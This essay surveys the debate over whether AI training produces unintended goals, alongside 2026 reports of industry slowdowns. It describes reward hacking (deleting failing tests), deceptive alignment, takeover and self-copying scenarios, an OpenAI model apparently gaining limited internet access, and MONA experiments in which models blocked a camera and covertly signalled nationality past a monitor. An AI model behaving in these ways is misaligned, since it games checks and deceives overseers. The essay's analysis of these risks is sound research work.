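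In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that cites "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means for a slowdown, but they did not call for an immediate one.

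### Slowing down in 2026

The companies' leaders moved closer to the letter's position in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. One would expect this if each company preferred to slow down provided that the others did, but also if endorsing a slowdown had no downside.

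Companies' actions are better evidence. Later that month, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The pause, which ended on 1 October, lasted 11 days according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if its safety work had not progressed enough.

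A company can stop despite competition, even if no other company does. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after selling shares to the public, when it had strong reasons to appear to be moving fast. But smaller research projects continued at Anthropic during the delay, and a pause on one model can move the work to another. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2%.

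The slowdown is also small compared with the recent acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI. At that rate, a year with a six-week halt in all progress would still bring about as much progress as 1.7 years at the old pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's caution that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks.

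The study also illustrates why trust is hard to establish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This worry is reasonable, but it means that competition interferes with the checks companies would need to stop competing.

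A law could replace some of that trust, and Amodei now argues that only a law would get widespread compliance. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that after Amodei's call in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The companies have continued to make their own proposals. In November, Pachocki suggested that they agree not to push their models past a set score for predicting text until safety monitoring catches up. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) points out that he named no first threshold and that no binding deal exists.

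The usual objection to an American law is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely copy American work. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy. It concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing power or automated AI research. Nobody has tried such a policy, but if these estimates are roughly right, the United States has more freedom to choose than its government's position suggests.

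That freedom may not last. Suppose a dangerous goal-directed system costs $10 billion to build today and the cost halves every year. A handful of companies and governments could keep it from being built now by agreeing not to build it. In ten years it would cost less than $10 million, and thousands of organisations would have to make the same choice.

So far, the companies have chosen to slow down for better safeguards rather than build a different kind of AI. OpenAI resumed training its frontier models, and Anthropic delayed its next model but didn't cancel it. Avoiding the risk in the way Shah suggests also requires developers to know when they are building a system with goals. Deciding not to build one on purpose won't protect anyone if ordinary training produces one by accident.

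## Whether training produces goals that nobody intended

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that a training program adjusts automatically. Developers write that program, but they don't set the weights themselves. Nobody can yet read the weights well enough to tell what, if anything, a model is trying to achieve, so it could have a goal that no developer chose.

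### From predicting text to passing tests

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model reads text written by people and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Over an enormous amount of text, the model learns facts, languages and styles of reasoning, because these help it predict what people write.

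Later, in reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a person or a scoring program rates them. The training program then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts.

Suppose a model's task is to repair a shop's accounting software. An attempt scores 1 if the software passes every test at the end, and 0 if it doesn't. The obvious repair needs a code library that is missing. In half of its attempts, the model stops and reports the problem. In 30%, it runs the same command again, which works 5% of the time. In the other 20%, it reads the error message and writes a replacement for the library, which works 60% of the time.

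Out of 100 attempts, 12 succeed through a replacement and 1.5 through repetition, so replacements account for 89% of the successes. If the training program simply teaches the model to copy its own successful attempts, the next two rounds look like this:

| | Stops | Repeats the command | Writes a replacement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 13.5% |
| After one round | 0% | 11% | 89% | 54% |
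| After two rounds | 0% | 1% | 99% | 59% |

The scoring program checked only the tests, but persistent attempts passed them more often, so training reinforced persistence. Training also reinforces planning if attempts that begin by reading the whole program succeed more often than attempts that start editing at once. The result would be different if a person scored each step by how closely it resembled a good programmer's work, because a careful attempt that failed could then score as high as one that succeeded.

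An attempt also scores 1 if the model deletes the tests that the software fails, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Suppose that the model at first does this once for every twenty times it writes a replacement, and that deletion always works. Each round of training multiplies the ratio of deletions to replacements by 1/0.6, so after six rounds deletion is more common than replacement. The developers didn't intend this, but so far it is only a bad way of doing an assigned task. The standard argument depends on a system having aims that extend beyond the task.

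### Wanting as a way of succeeding

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success will produce AI systems that want things. *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page of the book's online supplement, describes this as a tendency that appears once systems have impressive enough abilities. An AI wants something in this sense if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

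*The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, explains why this should happen, working up from rocks and thermostats to animals. A digger wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that if he moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight inside after two or three rounds.

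The wasp that caught on behaved as though she was trying to get the cricket into the burrow, and could drop a routine that wasn't working. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution keeps producing animals like this because general strategies for reaching an outcome overcome more obstacles than fixed routines do. They compare a driver who memorises the turns for each journey with one who learns the street map. In a town with 50 addresses, the first driver would have to memorise 50 × 49 = 2,450 routes to make every journey that the second can work out from one map.

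Planning can be useful before it is very good. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if planning didn't help animals until they planned as well as humans, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's and saved the energy. Training could likewise strengthen planning a little at a time.

This is a good explanation of why the model in the accounting example ends up finding ways round obstacles, but it doesn't show what the model will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against confusing a process that selects something with the thing selected. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the chess computer, wanted fame, promotion and scientific progress, while Deep Blue searched for chess moves. By the same reasoning, training that selects a model for passing tests could produce one that pursues something else. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a reason for alarm, but it is also a reason to doubt that the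 model must end up pursuing any one thing at all.

The comparison with animals has another weakness. An animal must keep one body alive all its life, so a lasting concern for food or safety helps it every day. A language model may repair accounting software in one attempt and translate a poem in the next. Persistence helps with both tasks, but a lasting desire for good accounting software doesn't help the model translate a poem.

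### Two explanations for an impressive feat

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) asks us to imagine an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that, without human help, founds innovative companies and runs them for years, or invents new scientific paradigms. It could not do this by acting at random. If a venture takes 100 decisions, and one option in ten is good enough each time, random choices succeed with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Something has to explain how the AI finds actions that work, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations are available in practice.

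One is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. The other is imitation, in which the AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it.

Byrnes thinks that today's language models get almost all their abilities from imitating people during pretraining. He thinks this keeps them from being ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't ruthless by default. He thinks a search for whatever best achieves an objective is ruthless by default, even if the objective sounds kind. If the objective is that a person should be happy, the search may select drugging her by force. Training meant to teach an AI that it's bad to lie would instead teach it that it's bad to get caught lying. Evolution gave humans social instincts that prevent most of this, and Byrnes hopes that programmers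 will find an equivalent, but he thinks nobody has yet.

He made the same prediction in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which discusses a plan for reinforcement learning agents that users could steer towards any behaviour they wanted. He expected such agents to cooperate only while doing so served their own interests.

Byrnes doesn't think consequentialist search is always dangerous, and he is happy for ruthless systems to play chess and design computer chips. A chess program searches relentlessly for a way to win, but its objective ends with the game. So even on his account, the danger depends on both whether a system does this kind of search and what goal the search serves.

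### Why imitation might run out

Byrnes's argument gives a reason to expect ruthless AI only if imitation can't produce AI as capable as anybody wants. To show that it can't, he points to human history. Since the Stone Age, people with the same kind of brain have invented language, science and a global economy worth about $100 trillion, without anyone to copy. An AI that could do the same would have to go far beyond the examples it learned from.

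In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes imagined millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. They could develop new sciences and technologies only if something determined which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up. Byrnes argues that the selection has to depend on whether ideas achieve anything, which reintroduces consequentialism.

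The influence of the original human text would also fade, and any restraint the models learned from people might fade with it. Suppose the models start with one library of human writing and learn from one new library of their own writing each century. After 99 centuries, human writing would make up 1% of what they had learned from.

Byrnes concludes that it makes little difference whether superintelligence comes from language models. Either they will go on imitating and some other kind of AI will overtake them, or somebody will find a way to give them the full power of consequentialism. He expects the resulting superintelligence to be ruthless by default in both cases.

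The commenter objected that this describes bad imitation, because humans invented writing and an AI that imitated them perfectly could invent something like it. Byrnes replied that language models copy what people know much better than they copy how people learn. If a model read the diaries of 1,000 people who spent a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, it would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes. He doubted it would learn how to make sense of a subject nobody had yet invented.

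This may be true of the models he had in mind in February 2026, but it is a claim about how well one training method works, and better methods could overturn it. The commenter also asked whether imitation might capture the way people make discoveries together with their social instincts. Human inventors pursue results and are mostly not ruthless. An AI that had learned to invent from them might be consequentialist in the same moderate way. (The commenter was testing the argument rather than defending current practice, and personally expected developers to create ruthless systems by accident.)

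How much of current models' ability comes from imitation is also disputed. Byrnes admits that his answer isn't obvious, and cites several papers from 2025 that play down the contribution of reinforcement learning. The commenter pointed out that developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning. If it now contributes a great deal, the behaviour of current models is better evidence about Byrnes's prediction, because he can less easily explain a well-behaved model by saying that it mostly imitates people.

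### A score is not a desire

Both arguments depend on the inference that a system trained to get results will care about results. Alex Turner, who proved the theorem about randomly drawn reward functions, objects to a common version of this inference, that a system rewarded in training will come to want reward. He thinks reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and the system need not care about the reward itself.

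The formula for a basic kind of reinforcement learning shows why. If θ stands for the weights, R for the score and p for the probability that the model gave to its attempt, then each attempt changes the weights by

Δθ = η × R × ∇ log p.

The last term is the direction of weight change that makes the same attempt more probable, and η is a small fixed number. R, the score, only determines how far the weights move. The model doesn't have to receive the score as input or represent it.

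After training on the accounting task, the model might have the goal of getting high scores, producing software that works, or doing what people ask. It might also have useful habits and no overall goal. All four kinds of model pass the tests, so the developers can't tell from the score alone which kind they have.

The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* applies a similar objection to a well-known story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In the story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on ratings from people, who make predictable mistakes. Suppose the raters prefer a comforting falsehood on 3 questions out of 100. An honest model gets 97 good ratings, and a model that works out what the raters want to hear gets 100. Training favours the second model, so Alex learns to maximise its reward. After deployment, it tries to take control from humans so nobody can interfere with its rewards.

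But after deployment there may be no raters and no score. To keep seeking reward, Alex would have to reinterpret it as something that exists outside training, such as a number stored on a certain computer, and want that for its own sake. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that this would be surprising. People who lose their religious faith don't usually dedicate their lives to what God would have wanted if he had existed. A simpler possibility is that a model might flatter people when they are rating it and otherwise keep doing the kinds of things that used to earn good ratings.

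Turner's objection makes it less likely that a trained model will have the score as its goal, but it doesn't show that the model has no goals. If the score doesn't become the goal, developers can know exactly what they rewarded and still not know what the model will pursue.

### Training tasks that end

Shah has doubted for years that reinforcement learning produces long-term goals, though his reasons have changed. In 2019 he observed that the systems of the time mostly repeated what had worked before and performed badly in new situations. He also thought it impractical to train an AI chief executive by having it run companies over and over, because each attempt would take so long. He expected developers to need another method, which might not produce a goal-directed system. He later gave up some of his doubt that reinforcement learning would be practical, and so some of his doubt that powerful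 AI will be goal-directed.

His current objection is about how far ahead those goals will reach. Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that developers might run reinforcement learning on tasks that last "a week or a month at most". His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised the current limit as a week. Shah's default prediction is that such training teaches a model to take any chance to get a high score by the end of the week, cheating if necessary. He thinks taking over the world would be a sensible strategy only for a system with much longer-term goals.

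Developers can't easily lengthen the tasks by buying more computers, because each round of training has to wait for its attempts to finish. If a skill takes 50 rounds to learn, training takes about a year with week-long tasks and 50 years with year-long tasks, however many attempts run side by side. But a fast AI may finish in a week what would take people a year. Developers can also score a long project before it ends, or run it in a simulation. Shah's limit therefore applies to how long training tasks run, and the work inside them could be much more ambitious than what a person could do in a week.

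A defender of the standard argument can reply that training on short tasks doesn't rule out long-term goals. One model's goal could be for the accounting software to work by Friday, and another's could be for it to work for the next ten years. If the software works on Friday in both cases, the models get the same score and training doesn't favour either. Training disfavours the long-term model only if its goal lowers its score on Friday, for example because it spends Thursday on improvements that will help next year.

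An AI with an unintended goal might still score well in training if it understood its situation. A low score would lead the training program to change its weights, and perhaps its goal, so it would have a reason to score well now and pursue that goal later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Evan Hubinger has developed the idea in most detail. He argues that training is likely to produce long-term goals because they are simple. "Working software" is a shorter description than "working software, but only until Friday", and neural networks tend to learn simple patterns.

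*Two Tales of AI Takeover* disputes that a time limit is always an extra condition on a goal, since baking a loaf, winning this chess match and arranging next week's appointments all have an end built in. A deceptive model also has to work out how doing each task well serves a distant goal, and to watch for an opportunity to take control. A model that just does the task can skip this work and score as well. Both sides rely on intuitions about what is simple for a neural network, which are hard to check while nobody can read the weights. Shah knows of no argument that rules out the spread from short-term to long-term goals, so he finds it plausible, but he doesn't expect it by default.

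A short time limit might also be poor protection against a very powerful AI. One reader of *Two Tales of AI Takeover* imagined an AI that cares only about its current task and spends the first half of the allotted time building a second AI, which takes over the world to make sure the task ends well. The reader added that an AI able to hack computers could extend the task indefinitely. This worry applies only to an AI that could seize control within a week or so, whereas one with long-term goals could wait for an opportunity.

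### Doing what it is told

People can pursue a result skillfully without caring about it beyond their job. A secretary may work hard on Monday to book a hotel in Lisbon and on Tuesday to find a lost invoice. She finds ways around obstacles on both days, but she has no lasting desire to book hotels or find invoices.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that training is producing models of this kind, though it agrees that they will have goals in a reasonable sense of the word. Suppose a rat has learned to walk three steps and press a lever. If we put it six steps away and it walks all six, we predict it better by saying that it wants to reach the lever than by saying that it takes three steps. In the same way, we can predict a language model by assuming that it is trying to do what its user asked, but its goal changes when the request does.

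The essay makes the point against *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, which argues that difficult scientific work requires goal-directed behaviour. Let e stand for a task and o for an outcome. The work might show that

for every e, there is some o that the model pursues.

The stories of AI takeover require that

there is some o that the model pursues for every e.

Even if a model pursues some goal in every task, it doesn't follow that it pursues the same goal in all of them. Training on very varied tasks may even discourage a shared goal. If a model always pursued one goal, that goal could often interfere with unrelated tasks, and each time this lowered the model's score, training would weaken the interference.

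*Two Tales of AI Takeover* also reconstructs an answer from Yudkowsky's remarks. If a model reliably chooses good plans for thousands of tasks, some part of it must apply the same standard every time and, to be useful, take account of effects in the world. On this argument, that standard is what the model really cares about. The essay accepts that there is a stable standard but sees no reason why it must be a desired state of the world. It could be "do what the user asked, honestly and without causing harm", which concerns how the model acts and so resembles a preference over histories. A model with that standard might try hard to get somebody to a meeting next Thursday, but have no interest in meetings once the request was over.

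Instrumental convergence implies that a model has a reason to protect even a temporary goal, such as wanting you to be on time next Thursday, from being changed before then. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that such a reason may not be sufficient. Anyone who likes money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people have stronger reasons not to. A model that wants you to be on time only because you asked would drop the goal if you no longer wanted it, like the assistant Shah described.

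Byrnes's example about lying suggests how this could go wrong. Developers also use scores to train the motive to follow instructions, and people base those scores on what they can see. When a user can't tell a finished job from one that only looks finished, a model that tries to satisfy the user scores as well as one that tries to do the job. If satisfying the user is easier, training favours it. The model would then have a stable standard concerning instructions, but not one that anyone intended.

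A goal can also outlast a task without being in the weights. In another scenario from the discussion of *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a model receives a page of harmless text with a typo that gives it a dangerous goal. It hacks into other computers, starts new copies of itself and gives each of them the same page. The copies then share a lasting goal that training never gave the model. This seems far-fetched as an accident, but developers who want agents to do long projects have to let them keep notes, and those notes can affect what an agent later tries to do.

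### Counting the possible goals

Some researchers argue that an AI will probably have a goal its developers didn't intend, because the unintended goals that would do well in training far outnumber the intended ones. Suppose a model that understood its situation would score perfectly in training with any of a million long-term goals, only one of which its developers intended. If all are equally likely, the chance that training produces the intended one is one in a million.

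Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject such arguments because the calculation treats the possibilities as equally likely, and nothing about training justifies that. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes Pope's parody, which applies the same reasoning to image generators. An image generator could begin each picture by drawing a llama internally, then delete it before producing what the user asked for. There are a great many possible llamas and only one straightforward way of drawing just the requested picture, so the reasoning would imply that image generators probably draw hidden llamas, which nobody believes.

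The same kind of counting would imply that neural networks are useless outside their training data. There are vastly more ways for a network to get its training questions right and all others wrong than to get everything right. Yet trained networks often do well on new questions, because training favours some of these possibilities over others.

Hubinger has since defended the argument in terms of simplicity instead of raw numbers. He claims that the basic logic of deception is simpler than that of doing what people want, so training is more likely to find it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* answers that this defense still compares models that have lasting goals, and gives no reason to expect a model to have such goals.

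That seems right, and it means that counting bad goals belongs to the second step of the standard argument. If we already had good reason to think that a model would have a goal of its own, the large number of bad goals that fit the training would be worrying, though the probability of a bad one would still depend on which goals training favours. But counting bad goals can't show that the model will have one.

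### What outcome-scored training supports

Training AI systems on results gives good reason to accept one version of the premise that they will pursue goals. If developers reward systems for completing long, difficult tasks, they should expect systems that plan, find ways round obstacles and persist until the task is done. This behaviour can arise without any developer intending it, and the argument for expecting it doesn't depend on theorems about rationality.

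The case that such systems will also have lasting goals is much weaker. Scores on separate, short tasks are compatible with either a long-term goal or a model that handles each task separately, and the arguments from simplicity and counting don't show that the long-term goal is more likely. A cautious developer can't dismiss the possibility, since a model that was hiding such a goal would score just as well. But the standard argument usually relies on the stronger premise that training will produce such goals by default.

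Shah and Byrnes disagree in large part because they have different systems in mind. Shah's prediction is about models that learn from tasks lasting weeks. In Byrnes's sealed world, the models spend thousands of years learning from the consequences of their actions, and no task ever ends. Developers who want an AI that keeps learning on the job for years would be moving from Shah's case towards Byrnes's.

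## Whether capable AI can be built without goals

If training on results tends to produce systems that pursue results, developers who don't want such systems could train on something else, or use AI only to plan and have people carry out the plans. Researchers have worked out several such designs. These designs answer the standard argument only if they can do the work people want from advanced AI well enough that people choose them over agents. Even then, widespread use of AI without goals might not be safe.

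### Planners that only report

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised the organisation now called MIRI, partly for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. In the definitions that *Tools versus agents* quotes, both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to a person, including the action's probable results and which other actions score well.

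Suppose somebody asks an AI how to prevent human suffering, and the two best plans it finds are to kill everyone and to cure all diseases. If killing everyone scores higher, an agent would do it, whereas a tool would only put it at the top of a list, and a person could reject it. This protection depends on the person understanding the plan. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's example of a tool, Google Maps, whose routes a driver can easily check. One critic replied that more powerful programs are much harder to follow. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, so it was hard to tell why it made any particular prediction.

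Karnofsky also sketched a tool as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores the outcomes, and reports the action with the best score. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, objected that the prediction step hid a great deal, and asked whether it would be trivial to turn the tool into an agent. In the sketch, this only requires changing "report" to "execute" in the last line. The program therefore shows that a system can plan without acting, but that is no reason to think its owners will keep it that way.

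### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "Comprehensive AI Services". Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit board, with limited time and computing power, and then stops. Together the services can be as general as a single agent because some of them develop new services. For example, if no service can read medieval handwriting, people can use the existing ones to build one that can.

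AI could speed up AI research in the same way. One service might suggest designs, another train them and a third test them, without any system rewriting itself. Drexler thought this was closer to how people develop AI than the picture of one self-improving machine.

A service may search hard for the best circuit board, but that task doesn't require it to have a goal about what happens next month. A collection of services is harder to judge, because it could have a goal that none of its parts has, like Carlsmith's automated chief executive. Drexler accepted that people could build agents out of services, but he expected them to have very capable services first, which could help them guard against dangerous agents.

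### An AI that explains and predicts

The most developed design for capable AI without goals is Scientist AI, from a team led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their system would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only actions would be to give probabilities.

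One definition of a goal is an arbitrary preference for one outcome over another. By this definition, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to recognise cats and dogs has no goal if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires a slight preference if its developers count mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

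Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories that would explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. The prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory.

Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software patch, and two theories about the patch take 20 and 23 bits to state. The shorter theory starts with 2³ = 8 times the weight. If the longer one makes the data twice as probable, the ratio falls to 4 to 1, so the weights are 80% and 20%. The shorter theory gives a 1% chance of serious damage and the longer one 50%. The inference machine answers

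0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%.

A system that relied only on the more probable theory would estimate the risk at 1%. If the owner accepts risks of up to 5%, Scientist AI blocks a patch that the other system would allow.

Its training data also differ from a language model's. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up the motives of the people who wrote it. Bengio's team would instead label most text as a claim that somebody made. For example, the training data would record that someone wrote "I don't want to die". The system would then have to explain why the person wrote that, probably by supposing that they wanted to live, but its training wouldn't reward it for producing such sentences itself.

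A pure predictor could still influence events. Suppose that if it announces a 5% chance that a bank will fail, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it announces 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which to give. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the forecast had no effect. In the later version of the design, separate code chooses between such forecasts by rules that people can inspect.

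### What the 2026 proof assumes

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety argument for the part of the system that makes predictions, called the Predictor. Its training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. Developers also must not choose between versions by checking whose forecasts turned out better in use, though they can add what they observe to the data for a later training run.

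The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If we group all possible Predictors by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000.

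The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a plot needs the Predictor to wrongly approve 20 actions, and each error has an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. But a single hidden bias could cause all 20 errors together, so the actual chance depends heavily on how the errors are related. The argument for a small C is that the training signal contains nothing about later consequences, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

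The theorem follows from its assumptions, but the researchers argue that C and R are small without having measured either in a working system. They also specify what the software that labels the training text must do, but give no algorithm for it. They acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the methods for generating theories had been tried only on short theories about particular subjects. Bengio's team has given reasons to think that a powerful predictor without goals is possible, but has not yet built one.

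The proof also covers only the Predictor, not the safety of agents built on top of it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such an agent, in which separate software receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor estimates the actions' effects. According to Wiblin, Bengio believes that this kind of agent can keep the Predictor's safety guarantees, but the published theorem doesn't establish this.

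### Approval in place of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep reinforcement learning but change what it rewards. (Shah was the senior author.) Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + approval,

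where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing how things turn out.

In one experiment on a small simulated grid, a program earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per move. A camera ended the session when it saw a box go in, but the program could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Pushing in one box in 6 moves would earn 0.94 points, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 15 moves would earn 1.85. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The program trained with MONA did not, because the reward for the second box came too late to count and the approval signal didn't favour blocking the camera.

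The other two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The scoring checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered difficult cases. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, such as a set of tests with the same answer. It scored higher in training than the MONA model, but its code did worse on good tests the researchers had withheld.

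In the loan experiment, the model summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to covertly signal nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but was more doubtful about the same finances when the researchers made her English. Neither summary mentioned nationality, so the monitor found nothing to penalise. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

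The overseer has to score each step on whether it looks sensible, because a score that depends on what the step achieves brings back the original incentive. When the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval score, the hidden messages returned.

These tests were small. The two with language models had only two steps each, and in the programming test the researchers had to tell the model it was a bad programmer to leave it room to improve. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers, or remove goals that a model acquired elsewhere. It does remove one reason training would produce plans that people don't understand, while still allowing long projects whose steps make sense to the overseer.

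### Whether people can keep part of the planning

Most of these designs leave some of the planning to people. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Shah's essay on coherence arguments, doubts that such systems can be both safe and competitive with fully autonomous planners. She thinks planning can't be divided so that people do an easy part and the hard part left to the machine involves no planning.

If a predictor answers questions about plans, somebody or something still has to decide which plans are worth asking about, and that is much of the work of planning. A plan with ten steps and ten options for each has 10¹⁰ possible versions, and a person who asked about one every minute would need about 19,000 years to get through them. Kosoy similarly argues that forecasting is hard if you don't know which features of the future are important to forecast.

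Shah replied that a machine can plan without pursuing goals. Google Maps searches through routes, but this doesn't lead it to acquire computers or resist being switched off. A more capable system might likewise find plans that people could carry out to get what they want.

Kosoy thought the comparison with Google Maps irrelevant, because its developers gave it its model of the world. A generally intelligent system has to build its own model, and any sufficiently good model implies that resources and power are useful. She also thought it made little difference whether a person or the machine carries out the plan. A person who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is effectively an extension of the machine, and a person who does understand it could just as well let the machine carry it out.

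Shah is right that knowing what money is good for isn't the same as wanting it, just as a historian can understand how a dictator seized power without planning to do so herself. But a planner that ranks plans by their results will recommend seizing resources whenever that serves its user's objective, even if it wants nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking Scientist AI for plans of action could bring back the dangers of instrumental convergence. A system's lack of goals protects people from what it might do by itself, but people who follow its plans still have to understand them.

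### Imitating somebody who has goals

Shah suggested that an AI that imitates another agent could act in the world without being goal-directed. Wei Dai objected that this can't work if the imitated agent has goals. He argued that to predict what that agent would do in a situation that isn't in the training data, the AI has to perform the same sort of computation as the agent. If it can't, it fails in new situations and is closer to a tool.

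Shah answered that people are only partly goal-directed, so a good imitation of a person would be too. If such an AI found a new kind of resource, he expected it to acquire the resource only if it was confident that the person would, and otherwise to watch or ask. He admitted that this assumed imitation learning that could resolve its own uncertainty. Current methods would extrapolate instead, and the AI might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it.

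He cited a mathematical model called the off-switch game to show why uncertainty about what a user wants helps. Suppose an assistant thinks that a purchase has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Buying without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the user will switch it off exactly when the purchase is bad, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the assistant has a reason to leave the off switch alone. That reason disappears if the assistant becomes certain about what she wants, and weakens if she often decides badly.

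Wei Dai's objection is weaker against Scientist AI. A detective who works out where a burglar would hide the jewels reasons like a burglar, but uses the answer to find the jewels. In the same way, the Predictor could compute what a goal-seeker would do and report it as a probability. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, a user could turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with some goal would do next and having other software carry out the answers. The objection applies to that combined system, which acts on the goal-seeker's reasoning.

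### What the designs give up

Even when MONA works, it can prevent an AI from learning useful strategies. AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn through MONA, because an overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems because they think the dangers are still limited. They expect it to become worthwhile when AI can find harmful strategies that people don't recognise. A company might well disagree about when that point has come, since using MONA would also mean giving up useful strategies that people don't recognise.

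Scientist AI would require a larger change. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts to build AI that is safe by design avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the usual way of training the best models. Bengio argues that Scientist AI need not cost more and might make AI more capable. Wiblin reports that critics worry it will arrive too late, because the leading models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match.

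Scientist AI would also be a weaker safeguard if it arrived late. Its designers want it to check the actions of ordinary agents, and they say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If the best Scientist AI were a year behind the best agents, it could safely check last year's agents but not the newest.

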